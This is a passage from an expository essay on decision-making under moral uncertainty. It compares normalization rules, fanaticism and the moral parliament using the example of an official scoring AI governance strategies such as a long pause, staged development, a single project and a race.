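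They offer two arguments for this rule. A view that gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, so the first argument measures a view's influence by its distance from such a view. Equal influence then requires equal variance if distance means ordinary straight-line distance, or equal range if it means the largest gap on any one option. The second argument uses the idea of voting power. It assumes that nobody yet knows how the decision-maker will divide her credences. Under equal variance, a tiny increase in her credence in any view then improves the expected decision by the same amount, as judged by that view. Counting only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change matters, instead supports a third rule, equal average difference between pairs of options. Equal variance is the only rule that both arguments can support, so they tentatively conclude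 that it is the best of its kind.

Dividing each column by its standard deviation makes little difference for the official's four strategies. The standard deviations are about 35.6 for survival, 37.0 for flourishing, 36.1 for fairness and 38.1 for process. Averaging the rescaled scores as before gives Long pause about 1.98, Staged 1.86, Single project 1.21 and Race 0.54. The order is unchanged because the columns were already about equally spread out.

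### How an option nobody would choose can reverse the verdict

Suppose an adviser adds a fifth strategy for completeness, a covert takeover in which one state uses AI to seize power over all the others. It scores 50 on survival, 20 on flourishing and 0 on fairness. On process it is so much worse than Single project that it scores −400 on the existing scale. Nobody wants to choose it, but under equal range the official must still rescale the process column so that −400 becomes 0 and 100 stays at 100. She adds 400 to each process score and divides the result by 5.

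| Strategy | Old process score | New process score | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 70 | 94 | 68 | 72.8 |
| Long pause | 100 | 100 | 72 | 72 |
| Single project | 0 | 80 | 44 | 60 |
| Race | 30 | 86 | 20 | 31.2 |
| Covert takeover | −400 | 0 | −56 | 24 |

Staged now beats Long pause, though the official has learned nothing new about either. The takeover has stretched the process scale, which shrinks the gap between the two options in that column from 30 points to 6. In effect, the stakes for process are now a fifth of what they were, and Staged wins once they fall below a third.

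Equal variance is less sensitive to one extreme score, but such a score can still change which option wins. With the takeover on the list, Long pause stays narrowly ahead of Staged, at 1.68 to 1.64. If the takeover had scored 0 on survival instead of 50, Staged would have won by 1.52 to 1.47.

Removing options can distort the ranking even more. Suppose the official narrows the choice to Staged and Single project and rescales each column for those two alone. Single project's 5-point lead on survival becomes 100 points, the same as Staged's rescaled lead on fairness. Single project now wins by 60 to 40, although it was 24 points behind in the original table. Equal variance gives the same result. With only two options, any rule of this kind preserves which option is better under each view but not by how much, so MEC becomes My Favourite Option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every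 such rule can therefore lead to the same kind of cycle.

They propose normalizing once, over all the choices a person might ever face, and keeping that scale for every decision. A decision can then matter more under one moral view than another. Whether to tell a lie, for example, could be a small matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian. The probabilities used to weight the possible choices also stay fixed, because otherwise the exchange rate between moral views would shift whenever the person learned something about the world.

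However, hardly anyone could apply the method exactly. To place Long pause on the process scale, the official would have to know how it compares with the whole range of things a person could do. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they want to know which choice is correct, and they treat how to find it in practice as a separate question. The official, who needs a usable procedure, could approximate theirs with a fixed reference list, agreed before anyone calculates a total, that includes terrible and excellent options as well as the real candidates.

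The list would protect her from advisers who add or remove options late in the process, but its contents would still affect the answer. Under equal range, Staged would win if the list included the covert takeover, and Long pause would win if it included only the original four strategies. Adding an option that makes extinction certain would shrink the differences between the other strategies in the survival column. If the chance of survival ranges from 80% under Race to 90% under Long pause, including an option with no chance of survival makes the range nine times as wide. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that a normalization that respects unanimous preferences cannot be independent of irrelevant alternatives unless it lets one view dictate the result.

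### Comparing views where they agree

Range and variance depend only on the pattern of a view's scores, but the official can instead look at the content of the views and find something they agree on. MacAskill and colleagues compare two kinds of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures, with an animal's life worth half a human's. In a world of 100 humans and 800 other animals, the natural comparison gives the humans a value of 100 on both views and adds 400 for the animals on the second. Giving both views the same range would reduce the second view's total from 500 to 100, so the humans would be worth only 20. Someone who came to care about animals would then have to care much less about people, which seems wrong.

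A third view can also make two views comparable when they have nothing in common. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure matters, artistic and scientific achievement matters, or both do. He is certain how he would trade one against the other if both mattered. It seems reasonable for him to use the same exchange rate to compare the view that only pleasure matters with the view that only achievement does.

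The official could do this with survival and fairness. Suppose 100 points of survival represent an increase in the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. She imagines that both criteria matter and asks how much chance of survival she would give up to move from Single project's fairness score to Staged's. If the answer is 5 percentage points, the fairness column should count half as much as it does now, and Long pause beats Staged by 66 to 58. If the answer is 20 percentage points, fairness should count double, and Staged wins by 88 to 84. The strategies tie at 15 percentage points, so she only needs to know whether her answer is above or below that. She also has to believe that the exchange rate still holds when only one of the two criteria is correct. MacAskill and colleagues argue only that a rational person could believe this.

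MacAskill and Ord use a similar method to estimate the stakes in Peter Singer's argument that failing to give to the global poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. They put the cost of doing as much good as saving a child's life at about $3,400. They think it would be wrong to refuse to spend that much even to prevent a one-in-ten chance of a child drowning. So keeping the money if Singer is right is at least ten times as serious a mistake as giving it away if he is wrong, and 10% credence in his view is enough reason to give. They are much less sure that refusing would be wrong if the chance of drowning were one in a hundred. These judgments put the ratio roughly between ten and a hundred, without any rule for rescaling.

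Two moral views can agree on several comparisons that each imply a different exchange rate between their units. Utilitarians count an extra year of life equally for everyone, while prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both hold that saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one, so one could try to put them on a common scale by setting the value of saving one person equal on both views. But the resulting exchange rate depends on the person's age. MacAskill and colleagues show this with a drug that gives people nine more years, using the square root of years lived as the prioritarian measure. For a 16-year-old, the drug is worth 9 units to a utilitarian and 1 to a prioritarian (√25 − √16). For a 64-year-old, it is worth 9 units to a utilitarian and about 0.54 to a prioritarian (√73 − √64). Setting the two values equal makes one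 prioritarian unit worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* responds to such difficulties by limiting direct comparison to classes of theories that share strong enough principles. His dissertation, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), argues more generally that the basis for a comparison should come from the theories themselves, including their explanations of why things have value, and not from a statistical rule. This suggests that the official should compare survival and flourishing first, since both partly concern the value of the future. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* similarly recommends merging the comparable theories with MEC before dealing with the rest.

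Makins instead proposes scoring each strategy by how strongly the official would want it if she supposed that a given criterion were correct. This puts all the scores on one scale because they all measure her desires. The scores also reflect her other concerns, including self-interest, which Makins intends because he sees MEC as a theory of what it is rational for a person to do given her aims. This method suits the lottery winner better than an official. Two officials with the same credences and forecasts could recommend different AI strategies because one of them would care little about fairness even if she supposed it to be the right standard.

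### Three scales and three verdicts in *No Easy Eutopia*

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, show how much the scale can matter for choices about the long-term future. They divide credence equally among three utilitarian views: one on which value has no upper or lower limit, one on which it has both, and one on which it has only an upper limit. The table shows how each view values four futures, with extinction set at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. "Common-sense utopia" is a society confined to our solar system, like today's but without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people now want.

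| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Upper and lower limits | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Upper limit only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing on the first view because it uses so little of the universe's available resources. On the other two views, its value is already close to the upper limit.

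Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If a near-best future counts as 1 and dystopia as the worst feasible future, the table's figures give these expected values:

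| Option | No limits | Upper and lower limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Upside-focused | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 |

The simplest way to combine the views is to average these figures, which assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally large on all three. The safety-focused option averages 0.53 and the upside-focused option about −333, which makes the latter far worse than extinction. This result comes almost entirely from the third view, on which a 10% chance of dystopia is a disaster.

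Equal variance gives a much closer result. It shrinks the third view's scores, which are spread very widely because of the enormous disvalue of the worst futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two options nearly equal, with safety slightly ahead. Their result depends on the probabilities they assume for different futures, which determine the variance. If the four futures in the table were equally probable, upside would be ahead by about 0.46 to 0.35.

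Their last method compares the views in pairs. The view with no limits and the view with only an upper limit both count bad things without limit, so it is natural to suppose that the worst future is equally bad on both. The best future seems equally good on the two views with an upper limit. Together, these comparisons multiply the stakes of the view with no limits by 10,000. With the table's figures, upside then gets about 1,667 and safety about 167. Depending on the method, the same credences and forecasts have strongly favored safety, produced a near tie, or strongly favored upside.

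Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first scale because it makes a view's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that people could affect a part of the universe more than a billion times larger than previously thought. This made the best feasible future more than a billion times better on the view with no limits. Because the scale always gives the best feasible future a score of 1, a benefit of a known size would then score less than a billionth of what it did before. Someone choosing between two familiar policies would have to almost ignore this view because of a discovery in astronomy. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* notes a similar effect in another proposed rule, which gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes than in small ones.

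If the official measures flourishing as a share of the best feasible future, she can use that share to compare strategies within the flourishing column, but not to determine how much the column matters relative to fairness or process.

In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an argument on the other side. People who did not yet know what their universe was like might agree to give the view with no limits most influence in universes where far more value was possible than in ours, which would leave it little influence here. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid strong conclusions, but think that on the most plausible methods more is at stake on this view than on the other two, at least in choices among futures better than extinction. Their argument against the first scale is persuasive, but it does not show which of the others is right. An official who chose between those by comparing their results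 would only be picking the scale that suited her.

### Views that only rank or forbid

Some moral views have no scores to rescale. MacAskill and colleagues give Kant's ethics as a plausible example. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly set such views aside, although they do not consider them unreasonable.

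For views that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule from voting theory. In its simplest form, an option gets one point under each view for every option it beats, and the decision-maker averages these points, weighting each view by her credence in it. Their example is a judge who must convict an innocent man, call a retrial, or acquit him, which would cause a deadly riot. She has 35% credence in a view that ranks the options in that order, 34% in one that ranks retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first and conviction last. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both recommend conviction. Under the Borda rule, retrial wins with 1.34 points, against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction, because every view ranks it first or second.

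They prefer this to rules that select an option that would beat every rival in a head-to-head vote, when one exists. Under any such rule, becoming more confident in a view can lead to a choice that is worse by that view's ranking.

If all four of the official's criteria only ranked the strategies, the Borda rule would give Long pause 2.2 points, Staged 1.8, Single project 1.4 and Race 0.6. This is the same order as before, but adding similar options can change it. Suppose an adviser lists two more versions of Staged, each slightly worse than the original on every criterion. Staged gains a full point from each, while Long pause gains less because it loses to both on flourishing. Staged then leads with 3.8 points to Long pause's 3.4. The official should therefore merge nearly identical options before using the rule.

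If only the process criterion lacks scores, she can use Borda points for that column and rescale them from 0 to 100. This limits the effect of the covert takeover, because an option at the bottom of a ranking cannot be 400 points below the next one. With the takeover on the list, Staged gets 75 for process and a total of 69, so Long pause still wins with 72.

Other views do not rank options at all. Makins mentions the Ten Commandments, which forbid some actions and require others without ordering the rest. Suppose the official's process view forbids Single project and permits the other three strategies. If she scores the forbidden strategy 0 and the others 100, Long pause still has 72, but Staged rises to 74 because the process view no longer favors Long pause over it. Staged also passes the separate check that an absolute prohibition requires.

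### If no comparison is possible

Some philosophers think the search for a common scale is hopeless. James Hudson argued in 1989 that the units of value in different theories cannot be compared, so nobody can hedge between them. Edward Gracely concluded that the only sensible course is to follow the theory most likely to be right. John Broome thinks most theories of value are incomparable. For example, average utilitarians think it wrong to halve everyone's wellbeing in order to quadruple the population, while total utilitarians think it wrong not to, and neither theory provides a way to tell which mistake would be worse.

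This is a strong objection to assuming that a comparison always exists, but a weaker argument that none ever does. MacAskill and colleagues point out that people often make such comparisons. We understand what it means to say that Laura once thought stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. Views that differ on only one issue, such as whether animals count, are also easy to compare on everything else. The sceptic could reply that Laura has only moved stealing higher up her list of wrongs. But if people compared only positions on a list, it would be hard to explain why so many find it sensible to avoid a small chance of doing something gravely wrong.

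Even an official who agrees with the sceptics does not have to fall back on My Favourite Theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that one can use equal variance as a fair compromise between views without believing that it reveals how they really compare. Sepielli objects that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, and that if a decision matters little under some theory, the theory's scores should reflect that. This is a good reason not to use equal variance where a real comparison is available. The objection is weaker where no comparison is available, because the official must still give the views some relative weight, and equal influence is at least a defensible starting point. Bargaining methods do not need a common scale.

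Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds a problem with this fallback. He had earlier defended My Favourite Theory with Torpman, but now argues that it can recommend a series of choices with a worse expected result than the opposite choices, according to every theory the person takes seriously. He extends the objection to My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and variance normalization, because they all avoid real comparisons between theories. An official whose credences stay the same can guard against this by setting the exchange rates between her criteria once and keeping them, because a total with constant weights cannot rise when every score in it falls. She loses that protection if she recalculates the rates for each new set of AI proposals.

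## Checking whether one high-stakes criterion decides everything

When the official works out how her criteria compare, she may conclude that one of them matters a thousand or even a billion times more than the table assumes. Under MEC, that criterion then settles the choice even if she thinks it is probably wrong. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a view with very low credence decides the choice because the stakes would be very high if it were true. Makins calls it "swamping" when the stakes are finite, and notes that some philosophers reserve "fanaticism" for infinite stakes.

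### How high the stakes have to be

Suppose the official multiplies every flourishing score by a number k and leaves the other columns of the illustrative table alone. The totals become:

| Strategy | Other three criteria | Flourishing | Total when k = 1 | Total when k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause | 72 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Staged | 56 | 12k | 68 | 116 |
| Single project | 24 | 20k | 44 | 124 |
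| Race | 14 | 6k | 20 | 44 |

Long pause scores highest when k is below 1.33, Staged when k is between 1.33 and 4, and Single project when k is above 4. So an official who gave flourishing five times its weight in the table would choose Single project, which lets one state settle the future permanently, even though it scores zero on both fairness and process.

Lowering her credence in flourishing raises these thresholds but never removes them. Let q be that credence, and keep the other three in their original proportions. On those three criteria alone, Long pause averages 90, Staged 70 and Single project 30. The totals are then

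Long pause = 90(1 − q)

Staged = 70(1 − q) + 60kq

Single project = 30(1 − q) + 100kq

Single project overtakes Staged when 40kq is greater than 40(1 − q), which means when

k > (1 − q)/q

The right-hand side is the odds against flourishing being the correct criterion. Staged overtakes Long pause at a third of that value. If the official's credence in flourishing is only one in a thousand, Single project wins if the multiplier is above 999, even though it is 60 points behind Long pause on the criteria to which she gives the other 99.9% of her credence.

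*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* generalizes this result. It calls a method fanatical at a given level of credence if, whatever views and options a person starts with, there are views that would dictate the ranking if added with no more than that much credence in total. MEC is fanatical at every level, however low, and the paper calls such methods "Pascalian" after Pascal's wager. The proof assumes the scores are already on a common scale, so the result does not come from a mistake about units.

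The paper's example is a robot in a burning building. It can enter an open room where someone has collapsed, or break into a closed room that has a 50% chance of containing four people. Under utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.99, the closed room scores −1 and the open room −2. Under a strict duty to rescue anyone in immediate danger, which has a credence of 0.01, the closed room scores −10,000 and the open room −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 for the closed room and −11.98 for the open room, so under MEC the robot enters the open room.

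An unlikely view can also decide the choice without any fanaticism. If two views with equal credence support opposite options equally strongly, a third view with a credence of 0.01 can reasonably break the tie. The problem with MEC is that a sufficiently extreme view can override any amount of agreement among the others.

### Why some views imply enormous multipliers

On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a linear view, the most value people could achieve grows in proportion to the resources they control. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal civilization that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

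A more modest view holds that nothing outside the Milky Way adds value. If the two views agree about the value of a good civilization in one galaxy, the best feasible future is worth 20 billion times as much on the linear view as on the modest view. If Single project raised the chance of reaching that future by just one in a million, the increase would be worth 20,000 times as much as a perfect Milky Way on the linear view.

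The same effect occurs in population ethics, the study of choices that affect who will exist. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) examine what happens when someone is unsure how to value populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and on the average view it is the average. In their example, one population has 4 people with a wellbeing of 50 and another has 16 people with a wellbeing of 25. The larger population is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view. With equal credence in each view, its expected value is higher by 87.5.

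A different exchange rate between the two views could reverse this, but for any fixed rate, the total view determines the choice once the populations are large enough. If both populations are a thousand times larger, the difference on the total view grows to 200,000 while the difference on the average view is still 25. A credence of about one in 8,000 in the total view is enough to favour the larger population.

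Greaves and Ord find this pattern in three kinds of choice: adding one person, helping people now alive at the cost of a higher risk of extinction, and making sacrifices now to settle other planets. The second kind covers many decisions about AI. Suppose an early launch of superintelligence would give each of the 8 billion people now alive one extra year of life on balance, but would raise the risk of extinction by one percentage point. These figures are invented. The official is 99% confident that only existing people count and gives the total view the remaining 1%. If future people would each live for 80 good years, the launch has a lower expected value than waiting once more than a trillion future lives depend on it:

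8 billion = 0.01 × 0.01 × 80 × 1 trillion

A steady population of 10 billion would have a trillion births in about 8,000 years, so this calculation does not depend on settling the galaxy.

Greaves and Ord's result applies only to views that score every outcome and rank outcomes consistently, and it concerns how good outcomes are rather than what people are permitted to do to bring them about. The winning view might also be a variant of the total view on which a new life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some critical level. Greaves and Ord think it very plausible that real populations are large enough for the effect to matter, although that depends on the exchange rate. They have some sympathy with readers who take the result as a reason to reject MEC, but they still prefer MEC to the alternatives, such as following one's favourite theory.

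### High stakes can favour any strategy

Large multipliers can also favor cautious strategies. If the official multiplies the survival scores instead, Long pause's lead grows. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom put safety ahead of speed because the resources people could use in total far exceed those lost in a year of delay, as the wiki entry *Astronomical waste* explains. If those resources would last a billion years, a ten-year pause would waste about one part in 100 million of them, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than that.

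A small change in the view can reverse this advice. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention "superlinear" views, on which value grows faster than resources. Someone with such a view would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly sooner. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider these views very implausible, but under MEC even a very implausible view can decide the choice if its stakes are high enough.

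A view that gives enormous weight to dystopia favours the option that makes dystopia least likely. Suppose the official has a credence of 0.01 in such a view, and thinks Long pause has a 2% chance of ending in permanent tyranny and Staged a 1% chance. Staged then overtakes Long pause if a dystopia counts for more than about 40,000 points on the table's scale. But extinction also prevents dystopia, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that views of this kind may favour it, so an official who followed such a view consistently might support Race because it could kill everyone.

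Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* that asymmetric views, which give suffering more weight than happiness, put no upper limit on the stakes, like the total view. They compete with the total view when populations are large.

Absolute prohibitions are the extreme case. If breaking a rule of fair process scores minus infinity, any credence in the rule is enough to rule out a strategy that breaks it or might break it. A one-in-a-million chance that Staged would bypass some country's consent would count as heavily against Staged as the certainty of doing so would count against Single project.

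### When several extreme views compete

Moderate views still have almost no effect on the result when several views are extreme. Suppose the official multiplies survival by m and flourishing by k, both at least in the hundreds of thousands. Long pause then scores about 40m and Single project about 24m + 20k. If both multipliers are a million, Single project wins by 44 million to 40 million. If she lowers k to 700,000, Long pause wins by 40 million to 38 million. The recommendation now depends on the ratio between m and k, and she can't estimate either with any confidence.

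Staged, the compromise that did well on all four criteria, cannot win in this situation. It scores lower than Single project on survival and flourishing, and the stakes on those two criteria are so extreme that Staged's large advantages on fairness and process no longer make any difference.

MEC may be unable to rank strategies when the stakes are infinite. One rule might forbid exposing people to a deadly risk without their consent, while another forbids withholding a technology that would save their lives. If breaking either rule is infinitely bad and every strategy has some chance of breaking one, then every strategy scores minus infinity. Makins adds that if an option is infinitely good on one view and infinitely bad on another, its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

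### Ignoring small credences or limiting value

The official could ignore any view with a credence below some cutoff, such as 0.01. This would not change the threshold of 4 in her table, because her credence in flourishing is 0.2. The exact cutoff would also matter far too much. If flourishing had a multiplier of 10,000, she would ignore it at a credence of 0.009, but it would determine her choice at 0.011. Like My Favourite Theory, the rule also depends on how she divides up the views. If she held twenty versions of the linear view at 0.009 each, she would discard them all despite being 18% confident that one of them was right.

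Another response is to deny that value can grow without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several ways to do this and find problems with each. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilizations, humanity can change only a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens out is almost a straight line, so the view is linear in practice.

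The limit would have to apply to the difference humanity makes. But someone who accepted such a limit could prefer a gamble with a lower chance of reaching some levels of total value and no higher chance of reaching any other. She would also need a way to combine good and bad. If she limited each separately, one star system's worth of suffering among 10²² stars could offset more than half of all the value people could achieve. If she subtracted the bad from the good before applying the limit, adding one pleasant solar system would make a future mostly great even if good and bad exactly cancelled out across millions of other galaxies.

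Even a convincing case for a limit would not solve the official's problem. If it made her 90% confident that value is limited, her remaining 10% credence that it is unlimited would still dominate under MEC. To prevent this, she would have to cap the multiplier itself. With a cap of 3, Single project could win only if her credence in flourishing was above 0.25. She would then be giving flourishing less weight than her own comparison implied, only because that weight was large.

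Equalizing the variance of the columns has a similar effect and a similar drawback. If the official rescales the scores of her four strategies this way, k cancels out, so Long pause wins whatever the value of k. But k cancels out even when flourishing really does matter more. Proponents of this method recommend fixing the scale across all the choices she might ever face. That avoids the problem, but a criterion with very high stakes can then dominate again.

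### Trimming extreme scores

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* borrows a different remedy from statistics, where researchers often discard outliers before taking an average. For each option, the rule ranks the views from lowest score to highest. It drops views from the bottom as long as their combined credence stays within a set share, does the same from the top, and averages the rest. With a share of 0.1, it drops the duty to rescue when scoring both of the robot's options, so the robot goes to the closed room.

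*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proves that this method is not fanatical at any level of credence up to the trimmed share, but is fanatical at every level above it. Trimming as much as possible leaves the weighted median, which is not fanatical at any level below one half. But if one view has more than half the credence, the median ignores all the others, however much is at stake. The paper acknowledges that this may be too serious a drawback and tentatively favours moderate trimming.

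A share of 0.1 would change nothing in the official's table, because each of her criteria has more credence than that. A share of 0.2 keeps Long pause ahead however large k becomes, but partly by dropping Long pause's score of 0 on flourishing, which is the main argument against that strategy.

The rule has a more serious flaw, because it drops whole views and may drop different ones for different options. Take two invented strategies, X and Y, and a trimmed share of 0.2:

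| Strategy | Survival (0.4) | Process (0.2) | Fairness (0.2) | Flourishing (0.2) | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 95 | 50 | 40 | 76.7 |
| Y | 89 | 88 | 49 | 39 | 78.8 |

X is better by every criterion, yet Y ranks higher because the rule drops X's best score, on process, but keeps Y's best score, on survival, which has too much credence to drop. The official could avoid this by removing exactly 0.2 of credence from each end, even if that meant counting only part of a view. But if a view had slightly more credence than the trimmed share, a small part of it would still count, and a large enough multiplier would make that part determine the ranking.

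### Asking why the stakes are high

None of these remedies takes account of why a score is extreme. Greaves and Ord's comparison between the total view and a view that counts only existing people suggests that the reason matters. The two views place the same value on improving an existing person's life and differ only in whose lives they count. More is at stake on the total view because it counts more people, and the official has no obvious reason to shrink that difference in stakes.

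An infinite penalty for breaking a rule, by contrast, only expresses "never" in a method that requires numbers. It doesn't measure harm, so the official can leave it out of the average and check separately whether a strategy breaks the rule. This handles absolute prohibitions but doesn't address linear views, whose high stakes come from reasons that the modest views partly share.

Makins's method of scoring options by the official's own desires could also limit the stakes. If the official imagined that the linear view was correct and found that she wanted Single project only three times as much as the table assumes, k would be 3 and she would choose Staged. Makins argues that instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people pursue their own aims, doesn't require the official's desires to grow in proportion to the stakes. Makins accepts that the method fails for anyone who thinks that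 judging an act to be right necessarily creates an overriding desire to do it. The method also lets people escape a demanding morality by not caring much about it.

### The case for accepting fanaticism

There may be a reason so many remedies fail. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The Devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. The next ticket is for a hundred years, with the probability cut by another 0.1%, and so on. Each exchange seems well worth making, but after 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

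Someone who makes every exchange is reckless, because she gives up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous. If she refuses at some point, she is timid, because she turns down a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Capping the multiplier is a form of timidity. The only other option is to deny transitivity, which implies that a series of improvements must end with something better than it began with. She could then say that each exchange is an improvement and yet the last ticket is no better than the first. But an official who gave up transitivity could switch from one option to another until she was back where she started, as she might under My Favourite Option.

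Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless answer, which he calls fanaticism. A *Summary* of his *In Defence of Fanaticism* compares a malaria charity that is certain to do a modest amount of good with research on positronium, an exotic form of matter, where the research has a tiny chance of producing astronomical value. Fanaticism implies that the research is better if the possible value is large enough. Earlier defences assumed that people should maximize expected value, but Wilkinson's does not.

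Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on things they cannot affect. Whether they should fund the charity or the research could depend on how good life was in ancient Egypt, because that changes the total value that either project would add to. In a second argument, Wilkinson imagines someone who knows she would prefer the research whatever she learned about ancient India. If she rejects fanaticism, she may still have to prefer the charity until she learns about ancient India. Both arguments assume that more total value is always better, so they have less force for an official who cares about fairness and process for their own sake.

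Recklessness has its own problems with consistency. If value has no limit, some gambles have infinite expected value even though every prize is finite. Whatever prize she won, the winner would have reason to swap it for another try. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues instead that people can rationally set decision theory aside when it gives bad results, as it does when the values are huge.

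Schwitzgebel's position reasonably describes what most people would do with the Devil's tickets, but the official cannot use it to decide when to stop trusting the arithmetic. A multiplier of 5 is not huge, and it already changes her choice twice over. Beckstead and Thomas's result also makes it hard to treat fanaticism as a defect of MEC alone, because someone certain about morality and unsure only about the facts faces the same choice between recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity. The official should expect any remedy to have some strange implications. She can reasonably prefer a timid method if she says so and does not present it as a neutral correction.

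### Whether these views should care less about this world

Someone who accepts high stakes in principle might still argue that linear views should have little influence here, starting from a bargain that different moral views could have made before anyone knew the size of the universe. Suppose the accessible universe is equally likely to be small or a million times larger. Suppose also that, without a bargain, a linear view and a local view, on which only people nearby matter, would each have half the influence in either case. They could agree that the local view gets all the influence if the universe is small and the linear view gets 60% if it is large.

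Both views would gain, with the local view's expected influence rising from 50% to 70%. The linear view loses all its influence in the small universe, but gains 10 percentage points where a million times as much is at stake. If the universe turns out to be small, the bargain requires the linear view to give way. Twenty billion galaxies are very few compared with a universe that could support unlimited computation. Someone with a linear view should care less about what happens in this universe the more seriously they take the possibility of such universes.

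Wei Dai returns to the argument in the 2018 essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* and concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept it. Nobody made the bargain, and it is not clear why a view should be bound by terms its supporters would have accepted in ignorance. The physics could also turn out differently. If the official gives some credence to people being able to affect an unlimited universe, the same bargain gives the linear view more influence in that case, and its stakes there would again dominate her calculation. The argument is a reason to doubt very large multipliers, but it is too speculative to justify a particular smaller one.

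### Varying the multiplier and the credence

Since no remedy is clearly right, the official should find out how much her choice depends on the problem. She can do this by varying k and q together and recording where the winner changes:

| Credence in flourishing (q) | Long pause wins if k is below | Staged wins if k is between | Single project wins if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 and 1 | 1 |
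| 0.2 | 1.33 | 1.33 and 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 and 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 33 and 99 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 333 | 333 and 999 | 999 |

If every value of k and q that she finds plausible falls within one column, fanaticism does not affect her decision. If the values spread across columns, she should say so rather than replace them with a single best guess. Suppose she is 99% sure that k is 1 but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is 1,000. The average is about 11, which makes Single project the winner at a credence of 0.2. That recommendation would come almost entirely from the 1% chance, but the average alone would not show this.

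Nobody can measure very low credences well, so they need particular care. With a multiplier of 2,000, Single project wins if her credence in flourishing is one in a thousand, but Long pause wins if it is one in ten thousand. She can hardly tell which of these credences she has by comparing bets on moral views with draws from an urn. When the choice depends on such a fine distinction, she has good reason to set the result aside and decide using the criteria she takes more seriously.

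She should also check the scores she is multiplying. Single project leads on flourishing only because the table gives it a 10% chance of a near-best future if humanity survives. If that chance were below about 7.4%, Staged would overtake it on flourishing, given the figures used to explain the score and similar chances of survival. Raising k would then favour Staged, however large k became. At her original credence of 0.2, the official could report that she would choose Long pause up to a multiplier of 1.33, Staged up to 4 and Single project beyond that. She could add that the last recommendation depends on the 10% forecast, and that lowering it by a few percentage points could overturn it.

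## Running a moral parliament

A moral parliament is an imagined assembly in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the official does what they decide. A view with a credence of 0.01 has one delegate in a hundred, however much its supporters think is at stake. This limits the influence of high-stakes views without putting every view on a common scale, which the official must do before capping a multiplier or trimming extreme scores.

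### From a metaphor to a procedure

Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. It first appeared publicly in Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), where he calls it a kind of metaphor and admits that it is under-determined. In his example, someone gives 10% credence to total utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The utilitarian delegates can trade influence on most matters for getting their way on the few they care about most. The person might then donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

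Readers on the forum LessWrong later tried to turn the metaphor into a formal model in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. The thread reproduces a comment by Bostrom that lists some of the gaps. He wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but had not fully defined it, and he had no rule for who sets the agenda.

Newberry and Ord gave the first formal account of the moral parliament in 2021. In the version they tentatively prefer, the delegates first negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, believing that a lottery will decide the winner and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes (proportional chances voting). In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

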